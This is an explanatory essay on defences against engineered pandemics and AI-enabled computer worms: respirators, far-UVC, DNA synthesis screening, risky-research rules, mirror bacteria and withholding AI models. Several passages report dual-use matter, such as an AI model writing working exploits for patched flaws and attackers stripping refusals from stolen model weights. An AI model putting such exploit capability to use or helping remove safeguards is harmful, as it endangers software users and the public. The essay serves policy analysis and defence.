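After COVID-19, the G7 countries set a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Scientists can now design one in a day, so nearly all the time is spent on testing, manufacturing and distribution. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people, according to *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023).

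An uncontrolled virus can spread widely even in 100 days. Omicron infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing. At COVID-19's early doubling time of 4.2 days, infections would grow about 15 million-fold in 100 days if nothing slowed them. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow only tenfold. A fast vaccine is therefore much more useful when other measures are holding R close to 1.

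No new pandemic has yet tested the 100-day plan. The American government set the plan back in 2025 by cancelling about $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt fastest.

Earlier detection would give every other measure more time to work. Gopal and colleagues propose sequencing the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and airports and looking for any fragment that is becoming steadily more common. This could detect a previously unknown virus, since any virus that causes a pandemic has to infect a growing number of people. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, has tested this approach on American wastewater.

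A warning is of little use by itself, though. Suppose an alarm sounds once one person in 1,000 has caught the virus. With a doubling time of 4.2 days and no response, half the population could have caught it 38 days later. Governments may also hesitate to impose costly measures when hardly anyone is ill. So people need defences they can put on the week the alarm sounds, or that are already running.

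### Respirators

Masks and respirators filter particles regardless of which virus they carry. N95 masks should block 95% of particles, but in tests cited by Gopal and colleagues, they blocked 79 to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57 to 86% when worn loosely.

Infections can fall by much less than the number of particles people inhale. GCSP estimates that someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious doses. A mask that blocked 90% of them would still let through 1,000. A powered respirator, which pumps filtered air into a mask or hood, would let through one to six.

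Tight rubber respirators can also protect well, but they need individual fitting and cause headaches or skin problems in most people who wear them for long. Powered respirators avoid the fitting problem because air leaks out rather than in, but current ones are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues want a quiet one that costs about $200, leaves the face visible and works without training, but nobody had made one when they wrote.

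### Cleaner air and far-ultraviolet light

Ventilation replaces contaminated air, and filters remove particles from it. If people breathe out virus at a constant rate, doubling the rate of removal halves the amount in the air. Airliners change their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when ventilation is on, and COVID-19 spread less readily in them than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that rate would be expensive and often noisy.

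Ultraviolet light kills germs without moving any air. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers usually point them at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet light (200 to 230 nanometres) seems to be much safer because proteins absorb it. It stops in the outer layer of dead skin and the film of tears over the eye, but viruses are so small that it passes into them easily.

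Far-UVC lamps could be a strong defence or a modest one, depending on which safety limit applies. In laboratory tests, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre inactivated about 90% of airborne pathogens. One American safety body allows a daily skin dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre. Spread over eight hours, that is about one millijoule a minute, equivalent to 70 to 140 air changes an hour. The main international body's limit is only 23 millijoules, equivalent to between three and seven air changes an hour. The real figures would be lower under either limit, because most of a room gets less light than its brightest spot.

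Their effect on actual outbreaks is much less certain. In 2022 GCSP said their ability to block transmission between people was untested, put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, and doubted that they would contain a new virus as contagious as measles. The evidence from older ultraviolet lamps is mixed. During an epidemic in 1941, measles spread much less in Philadelphia-area classrooms that had the lamps. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing, probably because children also caught infections on buses and at home.

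### Software that is harder to infect

Besides separating networks, defenders can make software harder to infect by writing it in safer programming languages, which prevent some flaws before the software ships. Slammer and Conficker both exploited a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and the attacker's code spills into the memory beside it. Languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind automatically. Google has said that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it began writing new code in such languages. Safer languages don't help against worms that log in with stolen or factory-set passwords, as NotPetya and Mirai did.

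Another general defence is to use a variety of systems. Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because a single flaw could affect most of the world's computers. If people divided their machines equally between two unrelated systems, a worm that guesses addresses and attacks only one of the systems would have half as many targets and half the R0. Slammer's R0 would have been about 125 instead of 250. Variety therefore does little to stop a very fast worm, but it protects the machines running the other system. An AI worm that can attack several systems would remove much of this benefit.

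AI can also write the fixes. In a 2025 contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and correctly patched 43 of them. Buterin expects this to favour defenders in the end. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that if everyone has good bug-finding AI, developers will find the flaws before they release the software. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (2026) reports that he also supports AI-assisted formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

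Buterin expects bugs to survive in software that isn't critical to security, because companies will prefer new features to fewer flaws. Worms would therefore still have plenty of hosts, such as television boxes. AI-written fixes also have to be installed, and owners often take weeks to install a patch or never do.

### Combining defences

No single defence has to bring R below 1 by itself. Suppose that a virus has an R0 of 6, and that cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, masks by 30% and quick isolation by 50%. If these measures work independently, their effects multiply:

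6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.26

An outbreak can still grow, but if people kept up the measures throughout, it would infect about 38% of the population instead of nearly everyone. A fourth measure that cuts transmission by a further 25%, such as a partly effective vaccine, brings R down to 0.95. Each introduction then leads to fewer than 20 cases on average.

However, the effects of measures that do the same job don't multiply. A filter that doubles the rate at which a room loses virus halves the amount in the air, and so does a lamp that doubles the rate on its own. Using both triples the rate, so a third of the virus remains rather than a quarter.

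Partial adoption weakens the combination more than one might expect. The table uses the same four measures and assumes even mixing.

| Share who adopt each measure | R if adoption of each measure is independent | R if the same people adopt all four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| 80% | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| 60% | 2.22 | 2.97 |

The last column is probably closer to reality, because people who wear masks are also more likely to isolate and get vaccinated. In that case, 99% of people would have to adopt all four measures to bring R down to 1. Defences that need no decision from the people they protect avoid much of this problem. For example, a ventilation system protects everyone in the building, including people who don't believe the virus is real.

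### Buterin's and Esvelt's programmes

Buterin relies heavily on this kind of multiplication. *My response to AI 2027* suggests that better air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold, taking measles from an R0 of 15 to 0.8. These are rough guesses about technology mostly still in development, and they assume wide adoption. If each measure reached 80% of its full coverage, and adoption of each was independent of the others, R would be about 2.

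Buterin also argues that defences can be useful without being reliable, because an attacker with a lot to lose might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing. This argument is more convincing for a government, or for an AI that already holds power, than for a terrorist who would be satisfied with partial success. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidental releases.

Esvelt starts from a harsher assumption, that somebody will release a pathogen much deadlier than COVID-19 in several places at once. He fears that food, water and power would fail because the workers who provide them had died or refused to go to work. His first priority is to give those workers protective equipment they trust, while everyone else stays at home. The lockdown would lower R, and the equipment would let the country sustain the lockdown long enough for it to work. Once everyone had protection, the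 country could eliminate the virus.

GCSP estimates that about 10% of Americans do essential work, including healthcare. Equipping these roughly 34 million people at $200 each would cost about $7 billion. That is a small fraction of what ordinary infections cost the country each year, but the figure depends on someone designing a $200 respirator. For infections that spread unnoticed, Esvelt relies more on early detection and on cleaning the air inside buildings.

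### How decentralised these defences are

People can use many of these defences independently, but they depend on a few organisations to supply them. A household can run its own air filter, but most people spend their days in schools, shops and offices, where building standards largely determine the air they breathe. Individuals can buy respirators, but Esvelt thinks perhaps only governments could afford enough for a whole population. Software patches come from the company that wrote the software, and automatic updates give that company access to millions of machines at once.

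The evidence on worms also favours some central coordination. In the simulations by Moore and colleagues, 100 large providers contained a worm better than the customers of more than 5,000 networks did. The Conficker group was voluntary and had no official sponsor, but it would have achieved little without the few organisations that control domain names.

Buterin's own proposals are partly centralised. *d/acc* suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment, but courts would have to enforce the liability. The paper's emergency brake on AI is more centralised, because industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week.

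These defences still differ from mass surveillance. A ventilation standard is public, applies to buildings instead of people and is hard to use against a political opponent. Automatic updates give a company far more power, so it is more important that outsiders can inspect the updates. Buterin prefers open-source technology and local control partly for this reason.

Neglect may be a bigger danger to stockpiles than abuse. In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals, thousands of ventilators and about 50 million respirators for a future pandemic. It stopped paying to maintain them in 2011, which saved less than $6 million a year, and much of the stock was gone or out of date when COVID-19 arrived.

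## What can prevention at the source achieve, and where does it fail?

Respirators, air filters and patches protect people and machines after somebody has released an agent. Prevention at the source tries to stop the release, usually by controlling a few suppliers, laboratories or companies instead of protecting billions of separate targets. It can stop even a very contagious agent, but it does nothing to slow the spread after a release.

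### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from a company or make it on a benchtop machine. They can assemble the pieces into the whole genome of a virus, so locking up samples of dangerous viruses is no longer enough. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

American screening guidance was voluntary from 2010. An executive order in 2023 made screening a condition of federal research funding, and another in 2025 overturned that order, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop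 machines from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the government's standards institute, NIST, has tested. New benchtop machines must refuse any job the software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The biggest gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier in the American market. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for such a law in June (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Drew Endy still considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt agrees that the policy will make misuse harder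 but finds some of the key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the policy leaves out machines already in use and other ways of making dangerous pathogens.

The European Union has no common screening rule. National rules differ or don't exist, according to a Council of the EU document. The Biotech Act would introduce screening and reporting duties across the bloc (White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*), but it was still a proposal in August 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*. Britain's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary for suppliers. American rules may partly fill these gaps, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American researchers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*,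 thinks this could spread screening around the world through economic incentives rather than diplomacy.

Partial screening works much better if attackers don't know where the gaps are. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, screening would catch 72% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none who knew which suppliers didn't screen and ordered from them.

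A newer problem is that AI-designed sequences may not look much like any known threat. Google DeepMind has developed a way to put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without harming their function (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). A supplier could use it to see where a design came from. This helps only if the AI tool adds the watermark, so it will probably do more to clear honest customers than to catch determined attackers.

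### Rules on risky research

Screening does little about laboratories that already have a dangerous pathogen and a legitimate reason to study it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment when the result could do serious harm to society. The seven include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules relied on a list of pathogens, while this policy depends on the likely consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Scientists must declare whether a project might qualify, and an independent board reviews the borderline cases. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless.

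This policy is also a rule about funding. An institution that takes federal money must report dangerous experiments that somebody else pays for, but the policy doesn't forbid them. It also doesn't generally forbid designing a new pathogen on a computer, as long as nobody makes it.

Even people who want strict rules have criticised the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. Marc Lipsitch, who in 2014 called for a moratorium on creating new pandemic pathogens, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gronvall said it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’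 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The pauses so far support the critics. The government stopped 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those projects remain on hold until agencies publish detailed guidance, due by January 2027. A rule limited to pathogens that could cause a pandemic would have spared most of this work.

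An EU directive of 2009 and British regulations of 2014 require all laboratories, including privately funded ones, to get official consent before working with genetically modified microbes in the two highest risk classes. But these laws mainly govern containment, so they don't forbid an experiment on the grounds that its product would be too dangerous to exist.

Better laboratory safety would reduce the risk from research that continues. In August 2026 NIH, the main American funder of medical research, proposed extending its safety rules from genetically modified material to all biological hazards, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). A few badly run laboratories may account for much of the risk of accidents, so inspecting them could reduce that risk more than adding paperwork for every laboratory.

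### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Prevention is easiest when nobody has yet made the agent, as with mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, because they identify invaders by molecular shape. The predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

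Some of these scientists had themselves worked towards mirror cells. They recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large effort, so there is time to agree on limits and there are few laboratories to persuade. Little would be lost, because chemists could still make individual mirror molecules for use as medicines.

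The main scientific doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food in nature, since most nutrients would have the wrong shape for it. Adamala and colleagues think there are enough nutrients without a mirror form for some mirror bacteria to survive. Waiting for proof seems unwise because the only experiment that would settle the question is itself dangerous. The funding ban in American research policy now covers mirror organisms, but 虎嗅网 reported in September that no government had passed a law against making them.

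### Software flaws that governments keep

A worm often exploits a software flaw that somebody has found and kept secret. The United States has a formal procedure for handling such flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. Officials from spy agencies and civilian departments weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger to everyone who uses the software, then decide whether to tell the manufacturer. The rules allow exceptions for flaws covered by a secrecy agreement, for example with a private seller. Britain published a similar procedure in 2018.

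The EternalBlue exploit shows how prevention at the source can fail. Halstead and Righetti note that the NSA had used it for at least five years before it leaked, and they estimate that exploits of this quality are worth around $10 million. The Shadow Brokers asked $560 million for their stolen tools, got bids of about $1,000, and eventually gave EternalBlue away. Microsoft had a patch ready only because the NSA reportedly warned it when a leak seemed likely.

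The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put the figure at 15 to 20%. Over five years, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is about 25% at the first rate and 56 to 67% at the second. AI will probably raise these rates, since many people can now use similar models to search the same software. Higher rates would make secret flaws less useful to spies and increase the danger to everybody else of leaving them unfixed.

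Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer is also only a partial solution, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Halstead and Righetti describe a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model wrote working attacks for 18 of 21 recently patched Windows flaws, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out.

### How much AI helps a novice in biology

AI companies can act at the source by making their models refuse dangerous requests. How much this matters in biology depends on how much the models would otherwise help. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and made fewer critical mistakes. But the trials didn't test whether people could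 carry out their plans. An earlier pilot in a real laboratory found no benefit from AI, though with only eight participants it was very unlikely to detect one.

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), with 153 novices. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without, a difference that wasn't significant. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The pooled results suggested that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. Mid-2025 AI therefore didn't enable most novices to complete the core tasks, though it may have helped a little.

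Models have improved greatly since then. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability. These are a developer's cautious judgements and do not show that novices can now succeed in the laboratory, but Hong and colleagues' result is not a reliable guide to models more than a year newer.

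Anthropic uses separate programs called classifiers to monitor conversations with its riskier models and block a narrow range of biological information. These classifiers work only on models that run on the company's own computers.

### What widespread worm-making ability could cost

Halstead and Righetti, of the research centre GovAI, tried to estimate how much damage AI could do by helping people make worms. They focused on "elite exploits", which spread without user action, give the attacker high-level control and work against widely used software. They see getting such exploits as the main obstacle to building a worm like WannaCry.

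Their risk model combines three estimates for each kind of attacker, from lone hackers to governments: the chance that they can make an elite exploit, the chance that they would be willing to launch a destructive worm, and the damage it would do. They compare a world without further AI progress with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers make an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. They estimate that expected damage from the first major worm would be roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in the second world.

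They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for direct estimates. Each wave of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | If AI makes elite exploits common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
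| Expected damage from all destructive worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The relative increase is more believable than the dollar figures. Halstead and Righetti estimate that major destructive worms did about $11 billion of damage in the 17 years to 2025, almost all of it in one year. They therefore find the survey's starting figures of $10 billion to $15 billion a year implausibly high, and give more weight to their other methods.

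The survey also covered two alternatives to immediately releasing the model for anyone to download. One was to keep the model on the company's computers, with refusals and protection against attempts to get around them. The other was to give four large software companies and three vetted bug-hunting organisations unrestricted access for four months before releasing it to everyone. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

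Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers. More skilled attackers could get past the safeguards, or steal the model's weights, remove its refusals and sell exploits to others. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws, and some argued that the eventual release would undo much of the benefit.

Halstead and Righetti warn that their evidence is fragmentary, especially on who would be willing to launch such a worm, and that the experts they surveyed may not be typical. They offer their numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The survey also predates Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, and both dates now look too late. Mythos produced 181 working exploits on a set of Firefox flaws where an earlier Claude model had produced two in several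 hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would meet their threshold.

### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic did something close to the second policy in April 2026, when it initially limited Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations. However long a company withholds its own model, its competitors can still release theirs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that gap applied to Mythos, an open-weight model would have matched its hacking ability by about November.

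Like closing a border against COVID-19, withholding a model therefore delays the threat by a few months, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. A six-month lead could therefore protect most of them against the flaws that defenders find first, but it would not protect devices that nobody will ever update, such as some television boxes. Halstead and Righetti expect the larger benefit to come 6 to 12 months after AI tools arrive, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions, so a six-month lead would end just as that benefit begins.

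If somebody steals the weights, the lead ends immediately. The closed-model policy in the survey assumed security that could probably stop a lone hacker making a moderate effort, but stopping a government's spies would be much harder.

### Is prevention as weak as the worst source?

The main objection to prevention at the source is that it is itself a weakest-link task. One careless laboratory, one supplier that doesn't screen or one state with a secret weapons programme can undo everybody else's work. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly ran the largest such programme in history. The treaty still has no inspection system.

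The best argument for prevention at the source is that there are far fewer sources than targets. The Global BioLabs project counted 51 maximum-containment laboratories operating in 2023, and only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, while there are about eight billion people and two billion computers to protect. Inspectors could visit all 51 laboratories in a year, although many more handle dangerous pathogens at lower containment levels.

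But each source has to be very reliable. The table gives the chance of at least one release in a year, assuming sources fail independently.

| Number of sources | Each fails once in 100 years | Each fails once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Cutting the number of sources to a tenth reduces the risk of a release about as much as making each source ten times safer, and may be easier. This is the strongest argument for doing the riskiest research in very few places, or not at all.

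The weakest-link objection applies much more strongly to deliberate attacks than to accidents. If all laboratories were equally risky and 80% of them eliminated their accidents, there would be about 80% fewer accidents. An attacker, however, can look for the remaining 20%. Prevention still helps against attackers if finding a lax supplier takes skill, or if a failed attempt alerts the police.

Prevention also helps in proportion to how often it succeeds, with no critical coverage to reach first. Other things being equal, preventing 60% of releases means 60% fewer epidemics, whereas vaccinating 60% of people against measles still leaves a large epidemic possible. So a control that sometimes fails can still be worth having, as long as nobody treats it as a reason to give up other defences.

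Open-weight AI is the hardest case for prevention at the source. Once a company publishes a model, everyone who downloads it becomes a source, and no later rule can reduce the number of sources. A virus's published genome also stays public, but an attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill to use it, while someone with a capable model needs only a computer.

### What central control costs

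Critics of central control worry about who gets to decide. The NSA judged that EternalBlue was worth keeping, and hospitals that had no say in the decision were harmed as a result. AI companies and governments now make similar choices about models. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led to the suspension of Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, for every user. A newer version is now public, but the episode showed that defenders can suddenly lose a tool that somebody else controls.

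Refusals also hinder honest work, because a security researcher asking a model to find a flaw looks much like a criminal asking the same thing. Halstead and Righetti note that safeguards on closed models make it harder for both attackers and defenders to benefit. Giving vetted organisations early access helps the large ones most. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be just as important to everyone's security but never get access.

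Advocates reply that the alternative also concentrates power, by giving it to whoever is most willing to do harm. A single person who releases a pandemic virus makes a decision for the whole world, and nobody can appeal against it. Advocates can also point out that control at the source need not mean watching everybody, since DNA screening applies to suppliers and their customers. Monrad and colleagues want access to stay cheap and easy for legitimate buyers.

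Some of these controls are easier to justify than others. DNA screening and the restraint on mirror bacteria place little burden on honest researchers and leave most biological research unrestricted. The ban on risky research is more burdensome because its wording is so broad. Withholding AI models is harder to judge, since people can use the same model to find flaws to fix or to exploit. Giving defenders access first seems better than releasing a model to everyone immediately or withholding it from everyone, provided that many defenders get it.

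Even cheap controls need money, and the November policy requires NIST to write the standards, test the screening software and check the suppliers only "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that the money will come in time. Gronvall supports screening but calls it only one tool among many. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether the next pandemic came from a laboratory or an animal.
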